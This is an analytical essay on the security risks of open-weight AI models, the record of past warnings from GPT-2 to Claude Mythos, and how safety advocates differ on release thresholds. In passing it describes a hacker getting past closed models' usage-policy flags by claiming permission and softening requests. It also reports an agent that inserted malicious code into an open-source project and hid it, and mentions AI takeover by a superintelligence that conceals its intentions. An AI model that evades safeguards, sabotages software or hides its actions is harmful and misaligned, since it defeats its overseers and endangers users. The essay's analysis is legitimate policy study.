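October's rise in disclosed flaws and reported break-ins is weak evidence against open models in particular, because it does not show which models, if any, the attackers used. An open model could help attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws, as the Firefox experiment demonstrated. But Lambert pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit the page before it can do harm.

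### What defenders gained from open weights

The best-documented benefit to defenders is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

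The Hugging Face example is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 than the model's defenders suggest. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which could not build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview. The company also needed help reading the records of an attack, which is a different skill from building exploits. It could still have used GLM-5.2 under a rule that kept Mythos-level models closed, but perhaps not under a stricter rule with a threshold near the ability of Opus 4.6.

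Hugging Face could also have used a closed model instead of an open one if the closed model had not refused its requests. Companies could avoid refusing defenders by checking who their customers are, but defenders would then need a company's approval in the middle of an emergency.

Z.ai argued more broadly for openness, writing that an open world "cannot have only open attack surfaces" and "must also have an open shield." It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet depends on. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

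Z.ai could do all of this without publishing any weights, just as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But publishing them lets a small security team use the model without being chosen by anyone, and without showing its code to a Chinese or American company. That is an advantage over Project Glasswing, which left Anthropic to decide who counted as a trusted defender. It is probably the main thing the public loses when such a model is kept closed.

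### The line after GLM-5.3

Someone who supports open models only below a dangerous capability threshold should probably conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 too early. If the threshold is Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, GLM-5.3 was so close that tests could not distinguish the two models. Releasing weights is irreversible, so it calls for some margin. A supporter who sets the threshold at OpenAI's Critical level could still defend the release. Supporters of this position can therefore disagree about it unless they have said in advance where their threshold is.

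The absence of a visible catastrophe has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have set its own threshold too low, in which case supporters of conditional openness should raise theirs and admit that restricting Mythos Preview disadvantaged smaller defenders for little benefit. Defenders may have used their head start to fix the worst flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Or attackers may not have made full use of GLM-5.3 yet. The public evidence up to November isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

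If the head start worked, the threshold for open release should depend on the date as well as on a model's capabilities. A model too dangerous to publish in April might be acceptable in September, once defenders have had time to prepare. Seger and colleagues allowed for this in 2023 when they wanted dangerous models closed "at least initially". A moving threshold would be a much larger concession than a fixed one to people who fear concentrated power, because open models would stay some months behind the frontier instead of falling steadily further back. But somebody would have to decide when defenders were ready, and Z.ai in effect made that decision for Mythos Preview.

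The most awkward fact for supporters of conditional openness is that Anthropic's restraint bound only Anthropic, and a foreign competitor undid it after 143 days. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by improving the security of government and private systems. Supporters of conditional openness can agree with most of that advice, since better security helps whether or not anyone restricts releases. A restriction is harder to defend if it stops careful developers and leaves the public with only the models of less careful ones. Z.ai's delay is a small sign that the division between more and less careful developers is not that sharp, and that a Chinese developer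 may accept part of the rule voluntarily.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that criminal groups rarely depend on one difficult task, so a model that excels at writing exploits would change their work less than an ordinary assistant that helps with many steps and that no company monitors. If he is right, a threshold based on Mythos Preview's exploits is in the wrong place, and open models had crossed the important one by June. The July tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed this because they measured how well the model attacked, not how much a criminal group could save by using it in private.

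GLM-5.3 also affects how later models are assessed. NTIA's marginal standard compares a new model with those already public, so another company could now publish an equally good hacking model and count almost no added risk. Under a fixed threshold at Mythos Preview's level, that release would be as unacceptable as it would have been in April. The difference will matter more when open developers approach Astra, which OpenAI put at its Critical level for hacking on 1 September. If they again take 143 days to catch up, they will match it around 22 January 2027.

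## Earlier warnings about open models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Long before GLM-5.3, open-source advocates had heard warnings that the next open model would be dangerous. They complain that safety advocates always say the danger lies just beyond the models people can already download. If so, a promise to leave harmless models alone would mean very little. The warnings since 2019 partly support this complaint. A few predictions were plainly wrong, and one lobbying group kept setting its limit slightly above the best open models of the day. But other people named a dangerous ability in advance and have not changed their threshold since.

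### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it would not publish the weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, write faked or abusive social media posts, and generate spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The company did not estimate how much harm GPT-2 would do or say at what level of ability a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

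Over the next nine months, OpenAI published larger and larger versions. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said it planned to release the largest one unless its partners' findings or observed misuse changed its mind. By then, keeping the weights private offered little protection. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, reproduced it in August.

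The full GPT-2 model came out in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the average score was 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to publish. Terrorism researchers had shown that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

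In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes an essay in which Clark looked back on the decision. Clark thought that people who forecast AI risks had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale, and severity of harms. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Willison notes that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 by then.

OpenAI's warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI had hedged it heavily, and it published the model when the feared misuse did not appear, as a promise of conditional openness requires.

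### Llama 2 in 2023

In June 2023, after the first LLaMA model leaked, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal accused Meta of failing to assess the risks properly (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*). Others wanted to stop the next model, and the blogger 1a3orn collected examples in a January 2024 essay on Ben's Bites. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, called on the government to prevent the release of Llama 2 and thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion of damage than under $1 million.

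Meta published the weights in July, and people made thousands of modified versions. Nobody has publicly linked the model to close to a billion dollars in damage. Ladish's forecast is the clearest failure among these warnings because he gave a number.

insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) reports that Holly Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September to demand that the company stop publishing weights. The announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe" and warned about "even more advanced models" to come. Some people who shared Elmore's worries about future AI objected to the claim about existing models because they feared that false alarms would discredit later warnings about models that really were dangerous.

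In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) distinguished present risks from future ones more carefully. They asked 17 people to pretend to be terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The participants spent one to three hours asking openly malicious questions of the standard Llama 2 and a version whose refusals a developer had removed for about $200. The standard model almost always refused, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much Llama 2 had added.

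Gopal and colleagues thought that existing models had "arguably" not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but wrote, "Future models will." They asked lawmakers to make developers who publish weights liable for catastrophes above a set size and to require them to carry insurance. A model without dangerous abilities would then cost little to insure. Because their warning was about future models, Llama 2's mostly harmless use doesn't refute it. But they didn't say what a model would have to be able to do to cross their threshold, so it is hard to say which later model's harmless use would count against the warning.

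### A limit just above the best open models

1a3orn wrote the January 2024 essay to rebut the claim, sometimes made by supporters of conditional openness, that nobody tried to ban the models people were already using. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had proposed strict rules for any model that took more than 10^23 operations to train, had 80 billion parameters, or scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Llama 2 exceeded the compute limit, and 1a3orn argued that the rules would in effect have banned publishing its weights. The Future Society, a think tank, wanted developers of models in Llama 2's class to be able to withdraw them after release, which is impossible with open weights.

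The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a separate lobbying group in Washington, also wanted developers to need a licence for models that scored above 70% on the MMLU benchmark, just above Llama 2's 68.9%. Commenters on *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* asked how it had chosen 70%. CAIP answered that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but that it wanted the government to have power over models well before they became dangerous. It saw little point in regulating models weaker than those people could already download, and said it might raise the threshold if better open models appeared before the law passed. One commenter replied that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%.

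CAIP did raise the bar, several times.

| Date | Where CAIP's strictest rules would begin | Open models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% on MMLU, among other criteria | Llama 2 scored 68.9% |
| January 2024 | 3×10^24 operations or 85% on MMLU | Falcon 180B exceeded the compute limit |
| July 2024 | 10^26 operations | Llama 3.1 used 3.8×10^25 |
| April 2025 | $1 billion spent on training | – |

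CAIP's January 2024 figures come from 1a3orn's account of an interview. As limits, they would have kept open models below the level of GPT-4, which scored about 90% on MMLU. Six months later Meta released Llama 3.1, which it called the first open model at the frontier and which took almost 13 times as much compute to train as CAIP's limit allowed.

In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made a different complaint, that Meta had apparently tested only the version with safety training, which users could cheaply remove. By then open models had passed the level that CAIP treated as high-risk in January, yet nobody has publicly traced a disaster to them. CAIP (2025) proposed exempting every developer that spends less than $1 billion on training.

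Even some safety advocates thought CAIP's limits were too low. The monitoring in CAIP's April 2024 bill began at 10^24 operations. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that nothing can make open weights safe, but he still thought the monitoring should have started higher.

CAIP's limit fits the critics' complaint well, and CAIP's own reasoning explains why the limit kept moving. If a regulator disregards any danger already posed by models people can download, it has to set the limit just above the best open model, and each release pushes the limit up. But the marginal-risk standard, which many open-source advocates had asked for, works the same way. A limit on absolute risk can stay fixed, although open models will eventually reach it.

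### Limits that stayed put

Some people defined the threshold by a dangerous ability instead of a test score. *Regulating Machine Learning Open Source Software* cites an August 2023 post by Jan Leike, then one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, who opposed open-sourcing models that can survive and spread on their own. Greenblatt's threshold two years later included much the same ability. Published tests of GLM-5.3 mostly concerned hacking, so they don't show whether open models have reached that threshold.

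At least one general forecast has also held up. In its response to NTIA's study, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that warns about human extinction from AI, expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to let more and more developers train and share models as capable as the closed models of the time, though it gave no date. Open models have since overtaken the closed models of early 2024.

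In 2025, Anthropic warned about the biological risks of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI warned about those of ChatGPT Agent. Both companies had already published thresholds. Neither predicted an attack, but both added safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI was still rating its models against the High level.

If the usual lag applied to biology, open models matched ChatGPT Agent by early 2026, and no public report has linked an open model to a biological attack. In the laboratory trial, closed models from mid-2025 gave novices no detectable help, which suggests that the companies took precautions earlier than necessary. But *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that unskilled, disturbed people might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. If so, the absence of reported attacks using models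 that couldn't teach a novice laboratory work is poor evidence about the risk from models that can.

### Claude Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview concerned a specific ability in a model that already existed. Nathan Lambert replied within the week in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled that people had called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 and after GPT-4, and that both waves "came and went". He thought people were again turning a specific worry into a general case against open weights.

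Still, Lambert took hacking more seriously than the earlier fears, because cyberattacks were already a problem, while the biological risk from GPT-4 had been more hypothetical. He accepted that hacking might be a "red line" above which publishing weights becomes "morally grey". He also took some comfort from the likely cost. He guessed that running a model with 8 trillion parameters, his rough estimate of Mythos's size, would take around 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, more than many attackers could afford.

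That reassurance lasted only until August, when GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Its parameter count was a twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill four H100s, although running it takes somewhat more memory. Lambert had warned readers not to rely on his figures, but the episode shows that reassuring forecasts can also be wrong.

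Criminals were already using closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these flags by claiming to have permission and wording the requests less aggressively. Investigators learned about the attacks because the hacker had left files on a hacked server. Uren thought that by June an open model running on the hacker's own computer could have done the same work.

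Reported break-ins rose after GLM-5.3 came out, but nobody has publicly shown how much open models contributed. It is too early to say whether the Mythos warning was right.

### When companies change their own limits

The table sorts the main cases into warnings that failed, thresholds that stayed put, and thresholds that someone changed.

| Warning or commitment | Threshold named beforehand? | Result |
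|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | No | Failed |
| Damage from Llama 2 (Ladish, 2023) | A dollar figure, but no dangerous ability | Failed |
| Licences for capable models (CAIP, 2023) | Yes | Changed: CAIP raised it repeatedly |
| Models that spread on their own (Leike, 2023) | Yes | Stayed put |
| Help with biological weapons (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | Stayed put while open models approached it |
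| Hacking at Mythos Preview's level (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes, through an existing model | Stayed put until GLM-5.3 roughly matched it |
| Anthropic's commitments to pause | Yes | Changed: Anthropic dropped them in 2026 |

Anthropic's original safety policy would have required the company to pause if it could not make more capable models safe enough, even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Open-source advocates have a separate reason to distrust Anthropic, because it dropped a voluntary limit on itself and now wants legal limits on others, although Amodei's proposed testing law would also bind Anthropic.

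OpenAI has also loosened its rules. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which is close to the harm that led the company to withhold GPT-2. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

All these changes loosened limits, whereas open-source advocates mostly fear tighter ones. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng warned that SB 1047 would let a small, unelected board arbitrarily change the compute threshold for fine-tuned models. In his essay, excerpted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark similarly argues that policies focused on risk tend to give a regulator a lot of power, and that governments are reluctant to give power back. CAIP's proposals and the companies' promises were never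 law, so their loosening is little evidence of how a regulator would behave.

### What past false alarms prove

In July 2026 Ng argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a meaningful share of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear in order to win rules that hurt competitors. He thinks models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but he compares AI to a hammer, whose effects depend more on its user than on its design. Trump officials had similar suspicions. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that they commonly thought people were overstating AI's abilities, and that David Sacks complained of a "doomer industrial complex".

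Failed warnings are a good reason to trust the same forecasters less. But how much a quiet year should reassure anyone depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a warning a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong there is no danger at all. If the warning predicts an 80% chance of visible damage within a year, and nothing happens, the chance that it is right falls to

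(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If it predicts only a 1% chance of catastrophe, a quiet year lowers the 50% to 49.7%.

Ladish expected large, visible damage from Llama 2, so its absence counts heavily against his forecast. Greenblatt estimated the risk of biological attacks at about 0.33% a year, and 30 years without one would lower an initial 50% confidence in that estimate only to about 47.5%. The absence of disaster therefore can't refute the warnings that matter most to safety advocates, and a few quiet years can't earn the advocates much trust either. Critics can reasonably ask for something they can check sooner, such as whether the threshold has moved.

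Many of the warnings were also explicitly about the future, including those by Gopal and colleagues and by Seger and colleagues. Clark observes in *Import AI 410* that many people who go into AI policy literally believe that powerful AI could one day end the world. Someone with that belief can consistently accept every open model released so far and still oppose a later one, but a person who just dislikes open models could claim to hold the same position.

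### What would make the promise believable

A safety advocate could make the promise easier to trust by defining the threshold before anyone builds a model that reaches it, and precisely enough that outsiders can tell when a model does. OpenAI refused METR's request to reveal its internal thresholds for biology, and Amodei has not said what his threshold is. A public threshold doesn't have to be permanent, but critics would need to know in advance who could change it and on what grounds.

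Whoever applies the threshold should also have no commercial stake in the result. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models that compete with open ones, while Z.ai benefits from publishing its own. CAISI is an obvious candidate in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June proposal by OpenAI to strengthen CAISI, write several state AI laws into federal law, and then override the states. Open-source advocates may distrust an assessor whose role a closed-model company helped design. A government agency can also have its own interests, and the Stimson Center's article warns that tighter control could concentrate power in US agencies as well as in a few companies.

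A developer whose model passes should be free to publish it without further permission. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* opposes new releases of cutting-edge open models until developers can show that nobody can repurpose them for harm. Hardly any general-purpose model could meet that standard, because almost any useful tool has some harmful use. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a proposal for US legislation, would test only for safeguards against four extreme risks and could license low-risk frontier models for open release. That is a fairer test, but the developer would still have to wait for the licence, so a slow regulator could block a harmless model.

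None of the critics discussed here has said that these terms would be enough, though Lambert comes closest. In April he suggested that if open models keep up at hacking, and Mythos does little to help defenders, people should monitor those specific abilities and perhaps regulate them. He also called for independent measurement of Mythos's effects, because he thought the world could not rely on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. A narrow public threshold with an independent assessor would fit these views, but he has not endorsed one. Meta (2024) told NTIA that it was "not dogmatic" about openness and had sometimes withheld tools it considered too risky, but it made those judgements itself.

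Jeremy Howard's position rules out such a bargain. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, he wanted laws to cover only the deployment of models, not their release. His earlier essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that access matters more as AI becomes more powerful, because without it only groups that can afford to train models, or are willing to steal them, will have the technology. On this view, the public most needs access to the models above the threshold. A fixed threshold and a neutral assessor might persuade someone who suspects that the threshold will change, but Howard objects to any threshold.

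## Scott Alexander's neutrality and the division among safety advocates

Scott Alexander expects open models to become dangerous and doubts that people can go on publishing them forever, but he thinks safety advocates should leave them alone for now. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and, according to thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2*, worked on Plan A, a scenario describing what its authors think the world should do about AI. His essay "Open Questions On Open Weights" came out in August 2026, soon after most large technology companies signed the letter defending open weights. Some people who share his fears want governments to stop all training of frontier models. Others would let developers publish weights only after independent tests.

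### Why Alexander would wait

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases his argument about AI takeover on closed models' lead over open ones, which he estimates at about six months. He argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, including the big companies, so open-weight hobbyists have no existing solution to undermine. If the companies solve alignment, their aligned models will have about six months to warn people and plan a defence before open models become as capable. He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that.

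The value of a six-month lead depends on how long the defence takes to build. Aligned AI might fix many software flaws in that time, but the vaccines in Amodei's example would take years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want a treaty.

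Alexander's argument about crime rests on his view that the public hates preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. He cites 9/11, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. He therefore thinks advocates should push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a "foreshock", would be too late. He thinks AI takeover meets that condition because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and because alignment research could take years.

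Hacking does not meet that standard. Alexander expects that criminals using open models will do billions of dollars of damage, and that everyone will then panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapses. Defenders using open models might also prevent the damage. He admits that accepting such losses sounds callous. But supporters of open weights are numerous and sure of their cause, and he thinks fighting them now would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail." He recommends that advocates publish their honest prediction and take no action.

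Alexander also sees merit in the case for open models. People who own their AI could be something like free farmers, while those who rent it on a company's terms would be closer to serfs. He can imagine other ways to avoid that outcome, but they are fewer and harder. He would be shocked if open models turned out safe in the long run, but he thinks their supporters deserve the chance to try. This is a larger concession than Amodei's because Alexander attaches no test or threshold to it. It is also temporary, since he expects the ban to arrive eventually and is only leaving the fight for it to someone else.

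A ban that follows a disaster can't recall the weights that caused it, so Alexander's approach works only if the models in circulation by then are weak enough to tolerate permanently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people can keep improving an open model after release, well beyond the capabilities its original safety tests showed, so models released before a ban could also become more dangerous after it.

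Governments would also have to know that an open model was responsible. The suspected theft from Binance in October 2026 was roughly on the scale Alexander described, but nobody has publicly traced it to an open model. Without that link, lawmakers have little reason to single out open weights.

### How suddenly biological attacks could get worse

Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier than hacking, but he takes some comfort from its history. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and the list leaves out plotters the police caught before they released anything. The classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. That doubling might raise the toll of an anthrax mailing from one death to two, and he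 thinks even that would make the government ban everything.

Alexander thinks the strongest objection is that there may be no attack to react to. Bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so models could go from slightly useful to devastating before anyone tries to use them in an attack. He accepts this risk, but replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will have alarmed people by then anyway.

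A rough calculation shows how much depends on the frequency. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. At one doubling every six months that is four and a half years, and at one a month it is nine months. Suppose it takes one year, and that people recognise an average of r AI-assisted attacks a year. If attacks happen independently, then

chance of no warning = e^(−r)

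The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of attacks. With one recognised attack every two years, the chance of a year passing without a warning is 61%. If AI raises the rate to two a year, the chance falls to 14%, which is the effect Alexander is counting on. But if investigators notice the AI's role in only half of those attacks, the chance rises to 37%.

The step from one death to two is also a poor guide to the attack people fear most, the release of a contagious virus. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so a slightly better attacker kills slightly more people. But someone trying to make a contagious virus has nothing to release until they complete every step. An AI model could quadruple that person's chance of success without anyone dying or noticing.

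Some evidence suggests that open models are improving in this area without much scrutiny. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reported that K3 had exceeded expectations on an OpenAI test of judgement in computational biology. Users said it had no biology safeguards, and he was concerned that open models don't get standard biology testing. He described biology as an area where "plausibly not much happens until suddenly quite a lot happens." However, the closed models of mid-2025 gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory, so the first doubling may have come late enough to leave time for a warning.

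### The groups that want a halt

MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, and in November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty's fifteen articles, which cover model training, the chips used for it, research, inspections and enforcement, but doesn't mention open weights.

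The treaty would still end new frontier open models. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 took about 4×10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5×10^24, so no developer could train either model again. The same limit would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training new frontier models. Critics of concentrated power object most to the part of conditional openness that lets closed companies continue above a threshold that open developers may not cross, and MIRI would not allow this.

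People could keep using existing models. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as "post-training" and caps it at 10^23 operations. Anyone could do less than 10^22 without asking. But nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform

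16 × 9.9×10^14 ≈ 1.6×10^16 operations per second

so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. That leaves plenty of room for ordinary fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 would fit on such a machine, but Kimi K3 would not, so a hospital that wanted to run K3 on H100s would have to do so under inspection.

One part of the treaty comes closer to targeting the open-source community. MIRI would restrict research on distributed training, in which people combine computers in different places to train one model. Distributed training could let volunteers train models without a large data centre, but it would also let a country hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training, citing an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5×10^24 operations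 to train now would fit under the limit in about a year and a half.

Their reply to people who would rather pause later directly challenges Alexander's method, though they wrote it nine months before his essay. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so limits have to come early. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling its training is no longer enough, and governments also have to control who runs it, which takes more invasive measures. With an open model, that would mean checking private computers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* similarly advises against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

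Alexander agrees with them that preventing takeover requires early action, but they disagree about whether open releases are part of that danger. The blogger danielms combines the two views and would halt frontier development but leave current open models alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting open weights as only one of six ways to keep dangerous AI from spreading. It recommends policies to restrict the broad release of models "with high-risk capabilities", and notes that authorities could avoid the problem by preventing such models from being trained.

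### Calling open models unsafe without asking for a ban

Mowshowitz's position is harder to classify. At the end of July, shortly before Alexander's essay, he published a post with a section titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", which could easily suggest that he wants to stop every such release.

His judgements of particular models are much milder. In *On Kimi K3*, written a week before the weights came out, he gave a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would be a serious mistake. He expected a modest increase in ordinary trouble. He was "absolutely not in favor" of banning Chinese open models in the United States, though he would consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure. When Meta released a small open model in August, he took it as a sign that the company was no longer at the frontier. He wrote in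 thezvi's *AI #181* that if Meta's open models became competitive, people could deal with that then.

So he accepts open models below some level of danger, and thezvi concedes that this level has turned out higher than he expected. He saw three possibilities for an open model as good at hacking as Mythos: defenders could fix enough flaws in time, everyone could suffer the damage, or someone could find a way to make the model safe, which he considers impossible. He expected a mixture of the first two.

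Like Alexander, Mowshowitz thinks small disasters caused by human misuse will probably come before any loss of control, but he is much less confident that anybody will act on them. Alexander cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the public reacting after the event, while Mowshowitz thinks the reaction showed that little will happen until people get badly hurt.

Each of them can cite events from that summer. Less than two weeks after the break-in, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), they asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. But the White House's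 August framework was voluntary and left out open models.

Mowshowitz also worries that a government that reacts only after a dangerous model is on everyone's computers will have to monitor what people do with those computers to keep control. He thinks refusing to release the model in the first place would have left everyone "a lot more free." This should matter to people who support open weights because they fear concentrated power, since Alexander's plan risks leaving the rules to a frightened government.

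### Testing before anyone decides

Some advocates would require tests rather than choose between tolerating open-weight models and banning them. In August 2026 Tech Policy Press published an argument that any government programme for assessing AI risks should include open-weight models, and that Congress should make the programme permanent and mandatory. According to the same article, however, some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models. In one, according to AISI, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done.

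Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes governments from Brussels to Beijing for promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of any model that may be able to create weapons of mass destruction, and says it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of one that can. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei similarly calls for testing to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more.

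These writers expect tests to provide the warning that Alexander expects from a small disaster, without anyone having to die first. But somebody has to make developers run the tests, and that means having the political fight that Alexander wants to avoid. A testing law for all powerful models could be a compromise, since he writes that he would support a good policy that happened to hurt open weights, as long as its supporters admitted the damage and didn't treat it as a benefit.

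*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an older thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, plays down the danger of a rogue open model spreading across the internet and treats AI seizing power from inside influential institutions as the greater concern. It accepts open models as long as they stay a year or two behind closed ones, as they were at the time, and would require a delay before release if they began to catch up. Open models are now around four to seven months behind in hacking, so the condition for a delay has arguably been met.

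### Opposing early releases to set a precedent

Some advocates would oppose an open release they consider fairly harmless, because they want to be able to stop a later one. Each release makes the next seem normal. Companies build products on open models and researchers come to depend on them, so a later restriction would hurt more people. A government that had already blocked one model would also have the legal powers and staff to block another.

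In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt says this doesn't persuade him. He argues that advocates would be starting a big fight over a demand they only half believed in, and that winning would be "somewhat questionable (and not that impactful)". This objection is serious for someone who thinks that even fairly dangerous releases probably do more good than harm. He is also unsure whether campaigning against open weights is ever productive.

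The record of early opposition to open-weight models mostly supports Alexander. The warnings about Llama 2 damaged safety advocates' credibility without preventing open releases. Mowshowitz complains that opponents of California's SB 1047 still use the bill, two years later, to discredit anyone concerned about safety, although he thinks it would not have meaningfully restricted open models.

That example also counts against Alexander, because if people accuse safety advocates of wanting to kill open source whatever a bill contains, holding back protects less goodwill than he hopes. Mowshowitz says the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, concluded that the bill would not kill open source but was awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds. He thinks a law that put no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on closed companies would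 meet the same complaint.

Safety advocates could prepare for later by putting their views on the public record now, which would take less effort than a campaign. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought it valuable for some people to call a release a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility if things go wrong. Greenblatt does not object to people simply saying that they find a release unacceptable, and Alexander recommends publishing honest predictions. The record helps only if the prediction is specific enough to be proven wrong, and Alexander's own forecast of billions in damage followed by a ban is more specific than most of the earlier warnings.

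### Were safety organisations really neutral?

Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have "remained quietly neutral" about open weights, and that he knows of none that focuses mainly on opposing them. He adds that he isn't fully up to date and asks readers to correct him. He says a few groups have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they present this as collateral damage.

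MIRI's treaty fits that description well. Redwood's Greenblatt advises against campaigning, and Amodei denies wanting a ban on the whole category. Mowshowitz goes further, saying that all the bills motivated by AI safety were carefully written to minimise their effect on open models, whereas the White House was considering a measure designed to maximise it.

The claim is weaker when applied to the past. Holly Elmore, who has since led the campaign group PauseAI US, organised the 2023 protest at Meta specifically against publishing weights. Two other groups proposed limits around the level of Llama 2 that year, and SB 1047 became less strict on open models only after months of complaints. This history gives open-source developers some reason to doubt that safety advocates will stay quiet.

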